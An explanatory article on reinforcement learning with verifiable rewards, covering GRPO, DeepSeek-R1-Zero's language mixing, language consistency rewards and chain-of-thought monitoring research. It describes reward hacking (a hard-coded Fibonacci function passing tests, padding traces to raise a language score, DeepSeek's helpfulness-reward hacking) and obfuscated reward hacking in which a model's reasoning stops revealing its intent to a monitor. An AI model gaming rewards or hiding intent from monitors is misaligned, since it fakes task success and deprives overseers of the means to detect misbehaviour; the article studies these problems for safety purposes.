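# How guides to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards treat unreadable reasoning and chain-of-thought monitoring

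## What do guides to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teach?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that passes its tests. It is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In an older post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network called the reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores each response. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name and a very simple version of the method, in which a correct answer earned a fixed reward of 10 and a wrong one earned nothing.

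*The RLHF Book*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, says the team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards." The name they chose, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards," is broader because it also covers tasks with no single true answer. A programming task, for example, can have many correct solutions, and a test can verify each one.

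Books, courses, lectures, tutorials and software documentation teach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to people who want to understand it or run it themselves. Readers have to write or choose a reward function, which is often only a few lines of code. The function shapes the model's answers and can also shape the reasoning the model writes before them.

### From a question to an update

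Training starts with a question, such as the RLHF Book's example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model produces several outputs, and because it picks its words partly by chance, some end in the right answer and some do not. A checker extracts the final answer from each output, usually by matching a simple pattern such as a number inside a box, and compares it with 77. The output gets a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program against test cases instead. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded outputs more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats, returning to the same questions many times.

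The best-known run of this kind produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on that model and its successor, reports that each training step used 32 questions, with 16 outputs for each question, and that training lasted 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek calculated the updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each output against the other outputs for the same question. The score is the advantage. For output number i in a group of n outputs with rewards r₁ to rₙ, it is

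Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

An output's advantage is the difference between its reward and its group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of 16 outputs are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one output is correct, its advantage is about 3.87. A correct output therefore counts for more on a question the model rarely gets right. When all 16 outputs succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, which covers reasoning models, describes recipes that drop such groups and refill the batch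 with more useful questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a small auxiliary reward, meaning an extra reward for something other than correctness, such as format, language or length. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, and half of them get a bonus of 0.1 for some feature of their style. The mean bonus and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the outputs with the bonus get an advantage of 1 and the rest get −1. The formula gives the same values when half of a group is right and half is wrong, so on questions the model has already mastered, a small bonus can steer the update as strongly as correctness would. Some later recipes weaken this effect. The RLHF Book notes that developers of models such as Magistral and MiMo normalize over the whole training batch instead of within each group, because of concern about biases in the original formula.

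### The chain of thought and the reward

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and on hard problems it can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). DeepSeek's prompt asked the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer between "answer" tags. The tags let a website collapse the reasoning and a checker extract the answer.

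An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone. If two outputs both end in 77, they earn the same reward, even if one adds the primes correctly in plain English and the other makes two mistakes that cancel out. DeepSeek chose this kind of reward deliberately, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains the choice by the hypothesis that reasoning patterns defined by people may limit what a model explores. The company also added a format reward, with the same weight as the accuracy reward, that depends on whether the reasoning is inside the required tags and not on its wording.

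The chain of thought still changes during training, because the advantage applies to the whole output. Reasoning that precedes a correct answer becomes more probable along with the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, institutes and universities, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the chain of thought to a network's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. They see this as an opportunity for safety, since text that has never been rewarded for looking good may contain things that a model learns to leave out of its final outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

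The guides also describe a drawback, which is that an outcome reward doesn't require the reasoning to stay in ordinary human language, so it may drift away from it with more training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed a mild form of this problem, since its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### Readability and monitorability

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing the intended task. Lambert says RLVR succeeded partly because mathematics and code give unambiguous rewards and so avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF. This is reasonable as a comparison with learned reward models, which DeepSeek avoided on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. But a checker can only reward what it tests. The RLHF Book illustrates code verification with a Fibonacci function tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns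 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else would pass all three tests and earn full reward without being able to compute the sequence.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and flags this and other misbehaviour. It can work because models often state their plans openly. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example from reasoning traces. When the monitor flags something, a developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person for review.

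Readability is how easily a person can follow a chain of thought, and monitorability is how well misbehaviour can be detected by reading it. A trace can have one without the other. A fluent English trace that never mentions the hard-coded 55 is easy to read, but a monitor reading it would find nothing wrong. A trace in Chinese may be useless to a user who reads only English, while a monitor that handles both languages could catch any misbehaviour it reveals.

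Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar separation in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and separately on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace that mixes languages scores about 2 for legibility, and one entirely in a language other than the prompt's scores 0. The second trace can still earn full marks for coverage if a translation would reveal every necessary step. A trace can also be fully legible and reveal nothing about the final output. Emmons and colleagues present both scores as proxies for how monitorable a model is by default, but say the scores cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade detection.

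*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats readable language as one of five conditions for monitoring. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the computation that produced the answer, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add to what the monitor learns from the model's actions. As recent examples, the paper cites Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought remains legible even though it is harder to monitor than those of past models, and OpenAI's disclosure of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra.

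### The guides and five questions to put to them

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 what reinforcement learning could do for reasoning. DeepSeek gave outsiders something to work from when it released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, publishing the models' weights and a paper that set out the formula, the rewards and many of the training settings. The method needed no reward model for mathematics or code, and libraries for running it, such as TRL, veRL and OpenRLHF, were available or soon would be. By 18 February, Open-Reasoner-Zero had published code and data for a similar run. Lambert calls R1 "the catalyst" for the wave of reasoning models that followed. Beginners can try the method on a small scale with an exercise in the RLHF Book that trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model to spell words backwards.

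Guides to this recipe differ considerably in purpose. Textbooks and lectures survey the methods and explain why developers use them. Code-along books have the reader build a working system. The sixth chapter of one such book, *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, from the technical publisher Manning, introduces GRPO with a chef analogy before explaining the procedure. Explanatory essays walk through the DeepSeek paper, often without code, while notebooks and library documents supply reward functions that readers can copy and run. An omission in a notebook may matter more than the notebook's length suggests, because readers may train models with its code.

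Five questions make such different works comparable.

1. *Does the guide report the language mixing?* A reader who hears only about DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scores has no reason to look at the traces.
2. *Which remedy does it describe, and for what reason?* DeepSeek used example traces written in a readable style and a language consistency reward, an auxiliary reward for keeping the chain of thought in the target language. A guide may recommend these for the comfort of users or as an aid to oversight, and the second reason needs far more evidence than the first.
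3. *Does it state the cost?* *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the language consistency reward slightly lowered the model's performance.
4. *Do its own example rewards read the text of the chain of thought?* A function that looks for tags exerts a different pressure from one that scores the words between them, even when a guide files both under "format".
5. *Does it warn that optimizing that text can hide misbehaviour from a monitor?* A warning need not be a prohibition. Korbak and colleagues caution that rewarding a chain of thought for brevity, style or inoffensive content might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, but they add that supervising the reasoning could also make it safer, and they ask for more research on the trade-off.

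Judging the guides fairly requires knowing each one's date and version, especially for the fifth question. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published the main experiment on obfuscated reward hacking, in which a model keeps hacking but its chain of thought no longer reveals the intent. A tutorial written in the first weeks after R1 could not have cited this experiment, so its omission there matters less than in an edition revised a year later.

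Online guides are harder to date because their text changes while the title stays the same. Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a version of the RLHF Book dated 16 April 2025, barely a month after the experiment. The print edition followed in July 2026, and the web text still receives corrections. A guide with no clear date must be at least as recent as the newest work it discusses. The slides of Lambert's lecture mention a DeepSeek model from 24 April 2026, so they date from then or later, more than a year after the OpenAI result became public.

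## What was wrong with R1-Zero's reasoning traces, and why?

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* usually mentions these faults together, but they are different problems. A bilingual person can follow a trace that changes language, and anyone else can read a translation. Translation doesn't help when a trace is badly organised or makes no sense.

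Some traces were clear. The paper prints part of one from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model squares both sides of an equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again, all in ordinary English. It is harder to say how common the bad traces were. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of how RLVR changes the language a model reasons in, notes that DeepSeek did not quantify the extent or direction of the language drift.

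### The training set-up

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text from web pages and e-books. The accuracy and format rewards did not limit what the reasoning could contain. DeepSeek also kept such limits out of the prompt, to observe how the model's reasoning would develop without them.

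The set-up also let the model move far from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. A habit such as switching languages could therefore become part of the reference, and the penalty would no longer discourage it.

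R1-Zero did very well on what the reward measured. Its final accuracy on AIME 2024 was 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning.

### Chinese and English in the base model

DeepSeek's paper says the base model's training data, which were mostly Chinese and English, "might be the cause" of the language mixing when no reward keeps the language consistent. The questions used for reinforcement learning were also all in Chinese or English. When DeepSeek later trained R1, it noticed mixing particularly when prompts involved several languages.

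*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows how much the base model can matter. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained three small models on the translations using GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. They then removed the formulas from each model's reasoning and counted how many of the remaining words were in the language of the question.

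OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, abandoned all five languages. On Chinese problems, the share of Chinese words in its reasoning fell from about 76% to 0.3% as English replaced them. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which were trained on more multilingual data, kept at least 92% of their words in the right language on Chinese and Japanese problems. The researchers call the drift "cross-lingual collapse." Its direction fits DeepSeek's explanation, since the reasoning moves towards the language that dominated the base model's training.

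However, the base model is a poor guide to which runs will collapse. Llama almost completely stopped using Ukrainian but kept 84% of its words in Thai, while Qwen kept 99% in Ukrainian and 8% in Thai. The researchers class both languages as lower-resource. Collapse also differs from what DeepSeek described in R1-Zero, which moved between two languages within one trace. When a model answers a Ukrainian question entirely in English, an English speaker could read its reasoning without difficulty.

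Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, looked inside the network for the cause of language mixing. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When they gave Hindi logic puzzles to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs, the intermediate layers mostly produced words in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written reasoning. Across three models and two languages, the correlation between the amounts of Latin script in the layers and in the written reasoning ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1.

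These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because the puzzles had only seven levels of difficulty and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. Wang and colleagues also left out R1-Zero because they lacked the computing resources to include it. Their results make it plausible that a model falls back on the languages it knows best, but do not show that this happened in R1-Zero.

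### A reward with no term for language

The base model cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, is built on the same base and rarely mixes languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares models at different stages of training on English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A program removed formulas and variable names, then recorded every point where the remaining text changed language. The table gives the results for the Chinese problems.

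| Model | Training after the base stage | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised, RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
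| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR and a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

None of these models switched language in more than 0.6% of cases on the English problems. Almost all the mixing was English appearing in answers to Chinese questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage that triggers language mixing. People mostly write example answers in one language, and human raters prefer to read one language, so supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both discourage switching, while RLVR does not. In the Qwen family, the share of problems with a switch rises from 8.8% for the instruction-tuned model to 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, which fits this account well.

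DeepSeek's models fit this conclusion less well. R1-Zero is the only model in the table that had only RLVR, yet it switched languages on barely more problems than DeepSeek-V3. It also switched on fewer than R1, whose training included a reward to discourage language mixing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts DeepSeek's account. They also call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary, because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

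They suspect the discrepancy arose because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled more randomly during training. Greedy decoding would hide a language switch that was possible but never the most likely continuation. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* offers some indirect support. When the researchers excluded the least probable words while Llama generated its training answers in Ukrainian, the model kept about 82% of its words in Ukrainian instead of 0.3%.

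The table also suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages differently from R1. Dividing the number of switches by the share of affected problems gives about two switches per mixed trace for R1-Zero and sixteen for R1. Yet R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language. It seems to have switched languages for long passages, while R1 scattered short English phrases through Chinese text.

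Fine-tuning can also cause language mixing. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning examples, on questions in four other languages. At least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were in English only. In most of the rest, the model quoted a non-English phrase from the question and then discussed it in English. The researchers attribute this pattern to the way the English training examples quote text. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they started from, so mixing can spread from one model to another through reasoning traces.

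The absence of a language term explains why nothing stopped R1-Zero from mixing languages, but not why mixing would increase. Suppose that half of the 16 outputs for a question mix languages, and that 4 of the 8 mixed outputs and 4 of the 8 unmixed ones are correct. Each half then has an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't consistently favour either, although chance may favour one on a particular question. If instead 6 of the mixed outputs and 4 of the unmixed ones are correct, the average advantage is about 0.26 for the mixed outputs and about −0.26 for the unmixed ones. Over thousands of questions, even a small difference in accuracy could make mixing much more common.

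### Does mixing help the model?

Li and colleagues looked for this mechanism in versions of Tina, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its GRPO training. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems mixed languages, and these scored higher on average than the others (0.438 against 0.281). By step 1,800, every response mixed languages, as we would expect if mixing were useful.

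The evidence is weak, though. At step 1,200, the unmixed responses scored higher (0.611 against 0.555), contrary to the paper's claim that mixed responses were "consistently" better. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/64, which would fit a sample of only 64 responses at each point. It is also odd that Tina mixed so much on English problems when two larger models, also fine-tuned on R1's outputs, never did so in the paper's main comparison.

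A more direct test is to stop a model from mixing languages and see whether it gets worse. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking all English words while it answered the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). English may have helped partly because some of its terms are shorter and less ambiguous. In its traces, for example, the model often used the English word "undefined" when dividing by zero. This takes one token where the Chinese equivalents take two, and those equivalents can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined."

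The result reversed on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's stronger Chinese reasoning on this type of question, which it had probably seen mostly in Chinese. They also found that the model sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem. They acknowledge that blocking words may itself disrupt a model's reasoning, so the 5.6 points could overstate the value of mixing languages.

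To separate helpful language switches from harmful ones, they then had the model finish its answer both with and without a switch at each of several thousand points. In the MATH500 data held back for testing, 241 switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, 204 did the reverse, and 1,699 made no difference. They also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help. When the classifier controlled the choice of language, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five divisions of the data. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or one extra problem out of 30. Better-timed switches might therefore help a little, but because helpful and harmful switches were nearly equal in number, much of the mixing probably had little to do with getting the right answer.

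Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reached a different conclusion. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and restricted which scripts the models could use in their reasoning but not in their final answers. On Hindi questions, restricting the reasoning to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning. Restricting it to Latin or Chinese script also helped on Arabic and Japanese questions. But allowing both scripts was no better than allowing one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that combining languages is useful in itself. On Chinese and English questions, restricting the reasoning to the question's own script made little difference.

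This last result appears to conflict with the 5.6-point drop that Li and colleagues found, but the choice of models may explain the difference. QwQ-32B-Preview switched language on 77% of Chinese problems, while two models fine-tuned on R1's outputs did so on 21% and 24%. Preventing mixing should matter less in a model that seldom mixes. The tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of logic puzzles, *Logic-RL* (2025), in which Xie and colleagues found that answers without mixing were more accurate. Li and colleagues discount that finding because it came from a small model and a single set of puzzles, an objection that also applies in part to Wang and colleagues' puzzle results.

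*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives the clearest case of a useful switch. Llama's accuracy on Ukrainian arithmetic rose from about 54% to 71% during training, most sharply between steps 100 and 250, as its reasoning changed from Ukrainian to English. The researchers explain the switch by the mechanism in the 16-output example above. Some sampled answers happen to be in English, those are correct more often, and the update makes English more probable. When they rewarded the model for staying in Ukrainian, it did so, but its accuracy improved less.

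Harder problems strengthened the effect. About 94% of Qwen's words stayed in Korean after training on Korean arithmetic alone, but only 14.5% did once the researchers added more difficult problems. Its accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 rose from 27% to 47%, although the extra practice on difficult problems may explain some of that gain. A model can also improve without changing language. In other runs, Llama gained 14.5 points in Korean and 16.3 in Thai while more than 80% of its words stayed in the language of the question.

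The studies provide better evidence that a model reasons well in its strongest language than that mixing two languages is a good way to reason. When a question is in a weaker language, switching to a stronger one can improve performance a lot. R1-Zero was already strong in both Chinese and English, so it had much less to gain from switching. DeepSeek found that adding a reward for language consistency slightly reduced performance. This may be because mixing helps a little, but the extra reward could also have lowered accuracy by competing with the reward for correct answers.

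### Traces that are unreadable in any language

DeepSeek's account of how it built R1 shows that mixing languages was only part of the readability problem. After the first round of reinforcement learning, which already included a reward for staying in one language, the model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read." When DeepSeek made new training examples from that output, it discarded traces with long paragraphs or code blocks, as well as those with mixed languages. It had also screened R1-Zero's own traces for repetition. R1-Zero's reasoning was followed by only a final answer, without a worked solution, so users had little else to read.

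Passages that seem meaningless are more troubling, because a reader cannot tell whether they contribute to the answer. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported many of them in R1. He gave the model 100 difficult science questions, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30. If that figure were right, R1 would have had a serious problem even after DeepSeek's efforts to make its reasoning readable.

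The figure depended on which company was running the model. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's code but sent the questions to Novita instead of Targon, the hosting provider Jose had used. The average fell to 2.28. The share of traces scoring 5 or more dropped from about 35% to 0.5%, and the share scoring 7 or more dropped from 20% to zero. The model also got fewer answers wrong, 29% instead of 40%, which suggests that Targon had been running R1 incorrectly.

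Jose accepted this in the comments, writing that bad set-ups had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he had also heard of a smaller problem, that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Another commenter reported similar difficulty reproducing the R1 results. The original figure is therefore not reliable evidence about R1. The repeat did not include R1-Zero.

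The two data sets also allow a rough check on whether the illegible text was useful. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the same questions at the second provider, where the reasoning was clearer. Jose replied that garbled text might still help a model more than no text, even if clear text would help more. In his own test, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions clearer reasoning went with either better or worse results.

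The same uncertainty applies to invented shorthand. An abbreviation that a model has come to use consistently can look like noise to a person or a grading model. A legibility score measures only how hard the text is to follow. To find out whether such text contributes to the model's answers, researchers would have to remove or replace it and see whether the answers change.

Training can produce nonsensical reasoning without lowering accuracy. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the AI safety research programme SPAR, trained models derived from R1 on mathematics. It varied settings including the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. Several runs, especially those at high temperatures, reached high accuracy even though their reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. DeepSeek had a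 related problem in the last stage of training R1, where higher temperatures made the output incoherent, so it lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for that stage. R1-Zero had trained at a temperature of 1 throughout.

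## How does a language consistency reward work, and what does it cost?

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero but controlled the language of R1's reasoning at several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on readable example traces, then added a language consistency reward to the reinforcement learning. Next it collected new example traces, discarded those with mixed languages, fine-tuned the base model again and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The reward is the easiest of these measures to copy because it is a single fraction, but it was only partly responsible for the consistency of R1's language.

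### Rewriting R1-Zero's traces

DeepSeek made the first example traces from R1-Zero's output. It gathered thousands of reasoning questions, sampled several outputs for each, and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used simple rules to filter out traces with repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the remaining traces in a more conversational style. DeepSeek prompted a language model with these examples to rewrite many more traces in the same way, and people checked the results.

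DeepSeek-V3 also tidied the reasoning, following the instruction "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." This step catches traces written entirely in the wrong language, which the filter would miss because they contain no mixing. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the worked solutions that R1-Zero had left out, with instructions to stay faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning.

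DeepSeek chose this style deliberately. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek preferred examples that use "I", begin by working out the question, and then reflect and check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles a person's thoughts, and mixed languages make it harder to understand. The paper also acknowledges that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. Because annotators and DeepSeek-V3 supplied part of R1's voice, a trace that sounds like honest thinking aloud is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

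DeepSeek also suggests that rewriting R1-Zero's raw reasoning could lose something, because that reasoning may have potential beyond what people currently know how to teach. It left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained for the same reason.

### The formula

Fine-tuning on clean examples didn't end the mixing, which reappeared during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore added this reward:

language reward = target-language words in the chain of thought / all words in the chain of thought

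A trace entirely in the target language scores 1, and one with 30 foreign words in every 100 scores 0.7. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards.

Suppose the model produces four outputs for an English question, all in the required format. Two are correct and two are incorrect, and one output in each pair mixes languages.

| Output | Accuracy | Format | Language | Total | Advantage |
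|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all English | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.25 |
| Correct, 30% foreign words | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, 30% foreign words | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.25 |

The mean total is 2.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Without the language reward, both correct outputs would have an advantage of +1 and both wrong ones would have −1. The language reward raises the correct English output's advantage by a quarter and lowers the correct mixed output's by a third. Correctness still determines which outputs become more probable. The format reward has no effect here because it raises every total and the mean by the same amount.

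The result changes if all four answers are correct and only the language differs. The totals are 3.0, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.7, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The whole training signal now comes from language, as it came from the small style bonus in the earlier GRPO example. The same happens if all four answers are wrong. Language therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and questions it always gets right become more common as training succeeds.

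Because the rewards are added without weights, a correct answer reasoned entirely in another language totals 2.0, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language. If a model could solve a problem only by switching language, it would earn no more for solving it than for failing in the target language. This probably mattered little for R1, which is strong in both English and Chinese. It would matter more for a model like the small Llama in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, which solved more Ukrainian problems once it reasoned in English.

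### Ways to earn the reward without clearer reasoning

Because the reward is a proportion, a model can raise it without removing any foreign words. A 100-word trace with ten foreign words scores 0.90. If the model adds another 100 words in the target language, the score rises to 0.95, even if those words only restate the question. In a group where every answer is correct, that 0.05 difference would be enough to give the padded traces an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

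The reward formula makes padding possible, but DeepSeek doesn't report that R1 padded its reasoning. Padding would also be hard to detect from length alone, since R1-Zero's outputs grew much longer during training without a language reward.

Anyone who implements the fraction also has to decide what counts as a word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and mathematical reasoning in any language uses many Latin letters. If the program counts variable names and code as English, a clear Chinese trace loses reward for containing them. For an empty chain of thought, the fraction is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Two programmers could both follow DeepSeek's one-line definition and train their models with noticeably different rewards.

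Even a perfect score does not fix the other readability problems, so DeepSeek still found some output chaotic after the round of training that included this reward.

### The second set of examples and the final rewards

After the first round of reinforcement learning converged, DeepSeek sampled new traces from the resulting model and kept only those with correct answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set, rather than the model that had produced the traces. Some of R1's language consistency therefore comes from imitating filtered examples.

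DeepSeek also trained six smaller distilled models to reason by imitating the same examples from R1's data. It used no reinforcement learning on these models, so they learned the cleaned-up style without a language reward of their own.

In the last round of training on R1, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, but added learned reward models for general requests. It gave the helpfulness model only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning. It gave the harmlessness model the whole response, including the chain of thought, to identify risks, biases and harmful content anywhere in the text. A trace could therefore lose reward for its content, which is a different pressure from a reward based on counting its English words.

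DeepSeek restricted the helpfulness model to the summary but still observed reward hacking, as the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

### DeepSeek's evidence on the cost

DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward but remained stable with it. With the reward, the model performed comparably on the math benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark.

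The experiment is good evidence that the reward keeps reasoning in one language. It also suggests that training on clean examples isn't enough, because this model had already learned from DeepSeek's curated traces and still drifted without the reward. The evidence about the reward's effect on performance is narrower, since it comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's 671 billion, and from one benchmark in each subject. DeepSeek doesn't explain why only coding performance fell. It may be because programming terms are mostly English, which would lower a Chinese trace's score when the reward counts Chinese words, but the experiment doesn't test this.

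DeepSeek also gives AIME 2024 scores for R1-Zero, R1 and three intermediate versions of R1, but these are not a reliable measure of how much making the reasoning readable lowers performance.

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% |
| First intermediate version | Fine-tuning on the rewritten traces | 59.0% |
| Second intermediate version | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% |
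| Third intermediate version | Fine-tuning the base model on the larger set of examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

R1 started from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, so no single model's score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. The base model scored 15.6% at the beginning of R1-Zero's training, so the rewritten traces raised R1's score considerably. The 3.9-point gap between R1-Zero and the second intermediate version does not measure the effect of the language reward, because the two models started reinforcement learning from different points and DeepSeek spent far less computing time on R1 (41,000 processor-hours for its whole training, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero). AIME has only 30 problems, so 3.9 points is little more than one problem.

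The rise from 59.0% to 74.0% shows that a model can improve a great deal with the language reward. To find out how much more it might have improved, DeepSeek would have needed to repeat that round from the same starting point without the reward. The 7-billion-parameter experiment made this comparison on a small model and found no clear loss in mathematics performance.

### What readers could know in January 2025

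The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper described the readable example traces, the removal of mixed-language traces, and the language reward, including how it was defined, that it was added to the accuracy reward, and that it slightly reduced performance. It also explained which text each reward model received. DeepSeek later expanded the paper, so the earliest guides had less to work from, but a guide from that month could still have described the main remedies and the reported loss of performance.

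Some of the details most useful for judging the remedies appeared only after the January version. That version left out the instruction to translate the traces, the description of the motive as product-driven, the warning about unwarranted trust and the scores for the intermediate versions. It mentioned ablation experiments, which compare training with and without a component, but did not name the small model or separate mathematics from coding.

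R1-Zero's AIME score was 71.0% in the January version and 77.9% in the expanded version, while R1's was 79.8% in both. R1's lead therefore shrank from 8.8 points to 1.9. Early readers, who saw only the larger gap, could easily have concluded that making the reasoning readable had also made it much better.

### Later language rewards

*Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, which were trained with a much smaller language reward. In early experiments without language constraints, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which Mistral considered coherent but undesirable for users. Mistral's goal was also broader than DeepSeek's, since it wanted the model to reason in the user's language.

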